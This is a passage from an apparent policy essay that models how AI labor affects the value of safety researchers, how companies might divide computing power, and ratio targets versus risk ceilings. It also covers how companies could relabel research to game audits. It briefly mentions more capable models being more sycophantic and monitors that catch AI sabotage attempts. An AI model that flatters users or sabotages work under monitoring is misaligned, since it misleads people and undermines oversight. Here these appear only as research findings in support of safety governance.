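| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses an elasticity of 0.7, estimated for labor and capital in US manufacturing, as a possible guide to AI research. At that elasticity, when a team's labor grows tenfold, another unit of labor adds only 13 percent as much as it did at the start, while another unit of computing power adds 3.5 times as much as it did at the start. A funder in that position should probably buy computing power for existing researchers before paying for another researcher.

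Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity σ for AI research from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies choose the cheapest mix of computing power and labor, σ can be inferred from how much computing power per employee changed in response. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make computing power and labor strong substitutes.

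Their other version of the model produced the opposite result. It assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it measures computing power by how many such experiments a company can afford. As models grew, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

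We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power. They used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which we used for the deadline, has an elasticity of 1, between the two results.

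### Two views of a researcher hired today

The elasticity between labor and computing power doesn't show how much of the labor should be human. Suppose AI systems do as much safety research this year as 1,000 people, and four times as much each following year. The starting figure is invented, and the growth rate is You's figure for growth in Anthropic's spending on computing power. Over five years, the AI systems would do 341,000 researcher-years of work, and 1,000 human safety researchers would do 5,000.

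In the additive view, total research labor is the number of people plus the number of AI copies. Whitfill and Wu assume this for a future AI that can fully replace human researchers. Someone who works on safety for all five years then adds 5/346,000 of the total, or 0.0014 percent. Without AI labor, the same person would have added 0.1 percent. By the fifth year, AI systems could do the person's five years of work in about ten minutes, if they could divide it up perfectly.

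This is less discouraging if dangerous systems arrive sooner. If they arrive after two years, AI labor will have supplied 5,000 researcher-years and people 2,000. Someone who works for both years adds 0.029 percent to the total, about 20 times the share added by someone who works through the five-year window. So on the additive view, human researchers should concentrate on work that is needed before AI labor becomes abundant, such as finding ways to check the AI systems' own safety research.

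In the multiplicative view, AI labor is useful only when people direct it well. They choose the questions, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and decide which results to trust. If the 1,000 people share the same AI labor equally, each produces as much as 257 unaided researchers in the fifth year. One more person, with as much AI labor as everyone else, raises the field's five-year total by 0.1 percent. That is the same percentage as without AI, but it now amounts to 346 researcher-years. Skill also matters much more. In the fifth year, someone who directs agents 20 percent better than average adds an extra 51 researcher-years, compared with 0.2 if AI labor did not magnify that skill.

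This calculation is generous, because it gives the new researcher's agents extra computing power. If the total is fixed, the newcomer takes some from colleagues. A July note by METR (2026) contains a formula that can handle this case. It models a researcher's output as

code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time spent on coding. Suppose β is 0.5, AI systems write all the code and people do everything else. One more person among 1,000 then raises the field's output by 0.05 percent, no matter how much code the AI systems write. The hire is worth half as much as in the generous version of the multiplicative view, and more than 30 times as much as in the additive view.

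### When each view is right

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a model in which either view can be right. In the model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can perform only some of them. The tasks are complements, so too little work on one holds back the rest. The model separates the amount of AI labor from what it can do. Tadepalli objects that the usual formulas leave out this difference and therefore imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

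If AI can perform a share α of the tasks, then H people can never produce more than

H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

however much AI labor they have. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. When α is one half, the ceiling is 5.9 times what the people could do alone. Near the ceiling, twice as many people can do twice as much research, as in the multiplicative view. But if AI can perform nearly every task, people and AI systems do the same kinds of work, and the model becomes additive.

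The table applies the model to 1,000 people who have AI labor equal to another 9,000.

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Total research, in unaided researchers | Added by one more person | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.10% |
| 50% | 4,200 | 3.4 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 9,200 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 90% or more | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.01% |

If every unit of safety knowledge is worth the same, a human researcher is most valuable when AI can do much of the work but still needs people for the rest (the middle of the table). If returns are logarithmic, AI labor always lowers the researcher's value (the last column). The value falls by a fifth when AI can perform half of the tasks, and by nine tenths when it can perform almost all of them.

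For now, research at the leading companies seems to be somewhere in the middle. Globaia, summarizing METR's assessment of Anthropic, reports that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code. A person who can review code or judge results well is worth more at such a company than one who can only write code.

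This may not last long. Claude's share of leading roles rose from about 1 to 26 percent in five months. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Much depends on whether AI progress starts to sustain itself, meaning that it keeps accelerating even if companies add no people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that this would happen only if each one-point rise in AI capabilities on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent since coding agents launched, though they think it has been rising. A shortage of human labor is one possible limit they list, because agents may lack the taste that some parts of research require.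 In Tadepalli's simulations, progress sustains itself in 49 percent of cases, and the more likely obstacle is how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, rather than the range of tasks it can perform.

A funder who thinks self-sustaining progress is close has two reasons to expect less from a researcher who needs years of training. The deadline would be nearer, and AI might be able to do nearly all of the researcher's tasks by the end of the training.

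### Which field AI speeds up more

AI labor helps capabilities researchers as well as safety researchers. If it speeds up both fields equally, safety researchers work faster but have less time, and the two effects cancel, as they can when both fields hire. The net effect on safety therefore depends on which field gains more.

AI will probably first speed up work that has quick, clear measures of success. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems become much better at optimizing AI research benchmarks without improving as much at broader tasks. Capabilities researchers have many quick, clear measures, including how quickly a model trains and how well it predicts text. Experimental safety work has some too, but conceptual safety work has few, so it would probably be among the last to speed up.

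Suppose AI makes the easily checked part of research ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part is 80 percent of capabilities research and 60 percent of safety research, capabilities research becomes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 2.2 times as fast. A 10-year window for safety research shrinks to 2.8 years, so the safety field learns 39 percent less by the deadline than it would have without AI. Safety researchers would also spend 87 percent of their time on the parts that are hard to check, up from 40 percent. A funder should look for someone who is good at those parts, even if another candidate writes code much faster.

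The evidence on safety research is thin but somewhat more encouraging. At Anthropic, safety research used twice as large a share of the computing power in research that AI carried out as in AI research overall, so its safety researchers do not appear slow to use agents. The Next Web reports that AI agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap on one safety research task, while two human researchers closed 23 percent. But that task had a numerical score, and AI should speed up tasks of that kind early. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence on Anthropic's acceleration also comes from tasks with clear answers, and that the estimate of a roughly twofold speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks.

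A shortage of computing power could also favor safety research. If capabilities researchers need ever larger experiments, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, AI labor alone will not speed them up much. Safety researchers may be less constrained, since few of the safety papers in the forum analysis described earlier needed a frontier model. Suppose the elasticity between labor and computing power is 0.7 in capabilities research and 2.58 in safety research, and both fields get ten times as much labor but no more computing power. Capabilities research then becomes 2.4 times as fast and safety research 4.6 times as fast. If new research is proportional to this combined effort, safety researchers would know almost twice as much at the deadline as they would have without the extra labor. If the elasticities were swapped, they would know about half as much.

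Neither calculation uses the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers. That ratio could stay at one to thirty while AI labor halved or doubled how much the safety field learned in time.

### Where more safety computing power would come from

A company can hire safety researchers from outside AI, but it has a fixed number of chips at any given moment and can use more of them for safety only by taking them from something else. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines where those chips should come from. In its baseline, a company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. The model uses the 18-month scenario described earlier, in which computing power doubles every six months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

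How fast the company learns about safety depends on the share of computing power it devotes to safety, not on the amount. With a constant 5 percent share, safety research gets eight times as much computing power at the end of the period as at the start, but the company learns no faster. A month of early safety research therefore adds as much knowledge as a later month with the same share. In the additive view, by contrast, early work is tiny compared with later AI labor.

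The company should therefore use more of its safety computing power early, relative to what it gives customers. Knowledge gained at the start reduces all the danger that follows, whereas knowledge gained in the last month reduces only the danger that remains. Customers also lose less when computing power is taken from them early, because each unit serves them better once the models have improved. If learning depended on the amount of computing power instead, the case for acting early would be weaker, because the company would have far more to use later.

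In the main comparison, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. If the company uses the freed computing power for safety, most heavily at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. In the hazard form described earlier, both reductions roughly halve the cumulative hazard.

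As in Gan's other papers, these results come from a scenario based on judgments about the split of computing power, the level of danger and the speed of safety research. They are not estimates of what extra safety computing power would do in the real world. If safety research responds much less to computing power than it does in the model, the same sacrifice by customers will achieve much less.

Taking computing power from customers has a different effect from taking it from capabilities research. If the company doubles safety's share from 5 to 10 percent for the whole period, it learns about safety 21 percent faster under the learning rule in Gan's companion paper on risk ceilings.

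If the extra five points come from customers' share, customers lose a ninth of their computing power. The company still reaches each new level of capability on the same date as before, and it knows 21 percent more about safety when it does.

If the points come from capabilities research, customers keep their share. The pace of capabilities research depends on the square root of its computing power, so the research slows by about 5 percent and the 18-month period lengthens by about 18 days. Safety researchers have a little more time before AI reaches each level of capability, so the company knows 25 to 27 percent more when AI gets there. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. Its customers have to wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that capabilities research will no longer need once the period ends.

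The best source of computing power for extra safety research depends largely on how much harm that last delay does. If the company can immediately give customers the freed computing power, finishing sooner is very valuable to them, and the computing power for the extra safety research should come from their share. If it can't, for instance because chips set up for training are poorly suited to serving customers, delay does them little harm, and some should come from capabilities research too. In the baseline, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the period ends.

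The result depends on how computing power is initially split. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports that, in one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. With so much going to research, a small cut causes little delay, so it is better to take computing power from capabilities research even if customers could use all that the cut frees. In the main comparison, however, the choice of source makes little difference to the risk. The best rule the paper tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

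A company could also move computing power from capabilities research to customers. IFP, a policy research group, includes this in its definition of pacing. It says that if automated AI research poses severe risks, companies would have reasons to shift resources from it to new applications or safety work. Moving five points to customers would slow capabilities research by the same 5 percent or so, but would not speed up safety research.

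The ratio of safety to capabilities computing power does not distinguish well between taking computing power from customers and taking it from capabilities research, though only the second delays dangerous systems. The ratio starts at one to 10 in Gan's baseline. Doubling safety's share raises it to one to 5 if the extra computing power comes from customers and one to 4.5 if it comes from capabilities research.

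## Deciding whether to set a ratio as a target

A funder can judge grants one at a time, but a regulator or a company's board needs a rule that covers many decisions at once, such as a required ratio of safety to capabilities research. That rule might work well even if the ratio is a poor guide to the value of one more safety researcher.

### Proposed targets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It describes this as comparable to funding for capabilities, although a third would be only half as much as capabilities received if all the rest went there. Its list of safety problems includes bias and defenses against misuse, so the target is easier to meet than under a narrower definition.

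In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured up to that date, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to this, according to six people familiar with its work. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team after both of its leaders resigned in May 2024. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later found that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

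One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 to 2 percent in the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1 to 2 percent in the first year without yet breaking its promise. The pledge would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total computing power as that total grew. If the total doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of it by the fourth year.

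More recent proposals use shares of a company's current computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the capabilities share. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would require 25 percent for safety only once models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169), and more after that.

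| Proposal | Exact unit | Safety compared with capabilities, if a company just meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of AI research and development spending | 1 to 2 |
| OpenAI's pledge | 20 percent of the computing power secured by July 2023, over four years | Not fixed |
| AI Futures Project | At least 25 percent of all computing power for published safety research and 70 percent for customers | 5 to 1 |
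| Larsen and Dean | At most 15 percent of computing power for capabilities research | Not fixed |
| ptd | 25 percent of computing power for safety, once models score 205 | Not fixed |

The AI Futures Project's target of a quarter is much stricter than Bengio and colleagues' target of a third, because it is a share of all computing power rather than of research alone. None of the figures is based on a measurement of how much safety research reduces risk. For instance, ptd chose 25 percent because safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of a nuclear plant. Most of that money pays for equipment and procedures, so that share is weak evidence of how much research AI companies need.

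### When a fixed share is best

A ratio is the right target if the value of the outcome follows a particular formula. Suppose a society has N researchers to divide between safety (S) and capabilities (C), and the value of the result is

S^a × C^b

where a and b are positive. Raising the number of safety researchers by 1 percent then raises the value by about a percent, and raising the number of capabilities researchers by 1 percent raises it by about b percent. One more safety researcher adds a/S of the value, and one more capabilities researcher adds b/C. If these differ, moving someone to the field where they add more improves the result. At the best division they are equal, so a/S = b/C. Since S + C = N, the best share for safety is

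S/N = a / (a + b)

The best share does not depend on N, the size of the whole workforce. If b is twice a, the best share is a third, whether there are 300 researchers or 300,000.

The headcount ratio is also useful here for comparing the two fields. If there is one safety researcher for every 30 capabilities researchers and b is twice a, the next safety researcher adds 15 times as much as the next capabilities researcher. But the ratio alone doesn't show how much either of them adds.

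A target of this kind need not be exact. If a is one third and b is two thirds, a safety share of either 20 or 50 percent achieves about 95 percent of the maximum value. The 3.2 percent in the running example achieves only 59 percent. A regulator confident in the formula could therefore do much good with a rough target.

### When the best share changes

The exponents may not stay constant as the fields grow. Suppose the value is ln(S) × √C, which gives safety research logarithmic returns. A 1 percent increase in safety staff raises the value by 0.22 percent when there are 100 safety researchers, but by 0.11 percent when there are 10,000. The best safety share falls from 30 percent in a total workforce of 330 to 18 percent in one of 56,000. A ratio that suited the small workforce would leave the large one with too many safety researchers.

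A ratio target causes a larger error when safety work has a threshold. Suppose making AI safe takes 3,000 safety researchers and any smaller number achieves nothing. A rule that one-third of the workforce must work on safety provides 2,000 safety researchers in a workforce of 6,000, which is too few. In a workforce of 31,000 it provides about 10,300, more than three times as many as necessary. The regulator should require 3,000 safety researchers instead of a ratio.

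The formula also assumes that more capability is good. If it does more harm than good, b is negative, and the value keeps rising as people move from capabilities to safety, so there is no best ratio short of ending capabilities research. With a at 1 and b at −0.5, a/(a + b) gives a meaningless safety share of 200 percent. Someone who believes that more capability does net harm might still support a one-third target as the most that companies will accept, but could not defend it as the best division.

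People who disagree about the right ratio may therefore disagree about whether further capabilities research is worth having. Even if they agree that it is, the derivation still assumes a fixed total workforce, whereas a company can meet a ratio while expanding both fields. Expanding both can leave safety researchers knowing less when dangerous systems arrive, as the deadline calculations showed.

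### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones sets a target without comparing the two fields. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps 10 years. If s is the share of income they spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of an average American's consumption. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 percent, the best share of income to spend is about 1.8 percent.

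Jones's full calculation depends on how the risk responds to larger amounts of spending. The baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which no amount of spending can remove, and assumes that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the rest. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for 10 years, even if people place no value on future generations. Changing one assumption at a time gives answers ranging from 5.9 percent, if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people give some weight to future generations.

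Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. But in 33 percent of runs the best share was zero, because the risk was very low or spending barely reduced it. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10 percent, instead of 2 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and the best share was zero in 13 percent of runs.

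A regulator who learns that safety research works better than expected may have reason either to raise a spending target or to lower it. If spending a year's national income would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, the best share of income to spend is 7.2 percent. That share rises to 15.8 percent if the same money would remove half the removable risk, but falls to 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the possible reduction.

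One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 2,000 times the pay of 600 technical safety researchers at the illustrative salary of $200,000. The safety field could not absorb that much soon, and the spending Jones considers could include protective measures other than research. Because Jones assumes how effective the spending would be, the results are better evidence that society spends too little than that it should spend any particular amount. They also don't support a target ratio between the fields, because the best safety budget would stay the same if companies doubled their capabilities spending without changing the risk.

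### Fixing the share or fixing the risk

A regulator could instead limit the risk directly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe at 1 percent per month, as judged by outside assessors. Because the US has a limited lead over China, the regulator may also want to promise that safety measures will not delay AI by more than about a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can meet both limits without knowing how productive safety research is.

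As mentioned earlier, no rule can do so in its 18-month scenario if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed. That bound comes from three steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling, for three companies together, is 0.0492, so safety research must reduce the hazard about 57-fold.
2. In units that each divide the hazard by e, this takes ln(57), or about 4.05 units of safety knowledge.
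3. Even with all its computing power devoted to safety, the developer learns only 0.236 units a month, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. It has 30, and 17.2/30 is 0.57.

(It is a coincidence that both the 57-fold reduction and the 0.57 bound contain the same digits.)

Developers also need computing power to build the model, so a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough in practice. Gan found a policy that works at 0.69. The developer does only safety research for the first year. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario, but customers get no service for 30 months. Gan's results don't show whether any policy could keep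 both promises at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

Fixing the division of computing power avoids this problem, because the pace of development then does not depend on how productive safety research is, although the risk still does. The table compares a ceiling with a rule that gives safety 25 percent of computing power, capabilities 7.7 percent and customers the rest. Under the ceiling, the developer slows down only as much as the ceiling requires and moves the freed computing power into safety. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

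| Productivity of safety research | Delay under fixed shares | Catastrophe under fixed shares | Delay under the ceiling | Catastrophe under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The ceiling can raise the total risk if the lower monthly hazard lasts for many more months. A developer whose hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month could still run a 77 percent risk over 30 months. This result assumes that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent when safety research is less productive. If weaker safety research also makes full speed more dangerous, halving its productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers that to 88 percent.

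The probability of catastrophe depends heavily on when the developer does its safety work. In the first row, it does little extra safety work until it reaches the ceiling, and the probability is 65 percent. If it started with the year of safety research, it could meet the same ceiling with a 2 percent risk. A regulator who sets a risk limit may therefore also need to require early safety work.

The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk limit to fixed shares, which give companies most of the extra time while their models are still fairly weak. The project would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and better models can help with safety research. Gan's results partly support this. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, the risk limit lowers the probability of catastrophe by 65 percentage points and fixed shares lower it by 63, with both rules adjusted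 to use a year of delay. If it doesn't, early safety research has a large advantage because it protects every later model.

Across ten versions of the scenario, fixed shares lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction. But if safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares raise the probability by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models and learns nothing from the delay. Like Gan's other figures, these are better for comparing how the rules fail than for predicting how much either would help.

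### Ways to game a target

Suppose a company spends 6 percent of its research budget on safety, the same share that Anthropic reported for its research computing power, and must reach a third. It could bring the reported share to a third by increasing safety spending nearly eightfold, by cutting capabilities spending by 87 percent, or by relabeling 29 percent of its capabilities research as safety research and changing nothing else.

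Companies can easily relabel capabilities research as safety research because so much research serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project proposes checking whether companies publish the work, rather than whether it is really safety research. A company that did capabilities research under this rule would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But strict publication rules might lead companies to keep their best models and code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The project therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spend it all on capabilities, and raising it once the rules work.

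Even honest safety research may advance capabilities. The project assumes in its projections that the 25 percent for safety speeds up capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on them would. Companies' effective capabilities research would then total 10 percent, twice the 5 percent shown in their accounts.

Larsen and Dean's cap applies to the capabilities side of the ratio, but companies could still describe capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the cap. They would largely ignore work that uses little computing power. Some safety research would then compete with capabilities research for room under the cap, but companies would gain less from mislabeling their research.

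Any of these rules also requires someone to check how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies can evade almost any limit on research if they have computing power that nobody monitors effectively. On their proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities might be using 21 percent, and a company required to use at least 5 percent for safety research could do none without being detected.

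A regulator could try to avoid these problems by setting a target for safety results instead, but a company could meet some of these targets by training a larger model. It might then take the higher score as permission to release that model. Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with general capability and the computing power used in training. These benchmarks include many tests of alignment, truthfulness and resistance to a fixed set of attacks.

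Some tests are harder to game in this way. Scores for calibration, bias and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had fairly low correlations with capability. More capable models did worse on measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of the risk that a model helps people build weapons. A company could not rely on scale to improve these scores and would have to work on the problem itself. These results are from 2024, so a regulator should repeat the comparison on current models before choosing a test.

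### The case for a simple rule

Supporters of a ratio can accept most of these objections and still prefer it to the alternatives. A regulator can set one without first estimating the probability of catastrophe or the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project adds that a rule about computing power applies equally to every leading company. If a rule instead depends on assessors' judgment, companies will press them for favorable results, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Officials could also take bribes to ignore a breach of a computing-power rule, but that would be easier for outsiders to prove.

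ptd defends the 25 percent target on similar grounds, while calling it plainly insufficient. The hope is that companies will accept a specific, moderate commitment, and that this will set a precedent for stricter ones. The author's own assumptions show how late it might come. If danger doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index, as the post assumes for simplicity, a model that scores 205 is about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra.

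OpenAI's pledge is evidence both for and against setting a target. The team did not get the chips it was promised, but journalists could compare what it received with the figure OpenAI had pledged. If the company had promised only to take safety seriously, it would have been much harder to show that it had fallen short. A yearly schedule and an outside auditor would have made the promise harder to break. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so that they can monitor figures such as how it divides its computing power.

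### Choosing a rule

The right measure depends on who is deciding and what they can find out. These questions are listed in the order to ask them.

1. Is the decision about one researcher or one grant? If so, estimate the marginal value directly, from what the person would work on, how many others are doing the same work and how long the results have to become useful. The ratio belongs in the estimate only if the funder believes that the outcome depends on it, and the funder then also needs a view about what ratio the world requires.

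2. Does a particular piece of safety work have to exist before a model is safe to train or release? An absolute milestone is best here, such as a monitoring system that catches a set share of sabotage attempts in independent tests. Bengio and colleagues want companies to make such commitments in advance, specifying what they will do if a model shows a given dangerous ability. Pacing as IFP defines it likewise starts only once research crosses a set threshold. The test for the milestone should not be one that a company can pass just by making its model larger.

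3. Can independent assessors estimate the risk, and is there good evidence that safety research reduces it? A risk limit then makes sense, if there is enough time to meet it. The regulator can check this by dividing the safety knowledge required by the fastest rate at which companies could produce it, using the lowest productivity that the evidence cannot rule out. If the answer is longer than the permitted time, the regulator must loosen the limit, allow more delay or find a way to make safety research more productive.

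4. If the regulator has to act before anyone can answer those questions, a ratio is a reasonable temporary rule. It should apply to computing power rather than job titles, and specify the total, the period and the auditor. It should also limit capabilities research directly, so that a company cannot comply by expanding both fields. The regulator can start with a low safety share, see what research it produces, and raise the share or replace the rule as the evidence improves.
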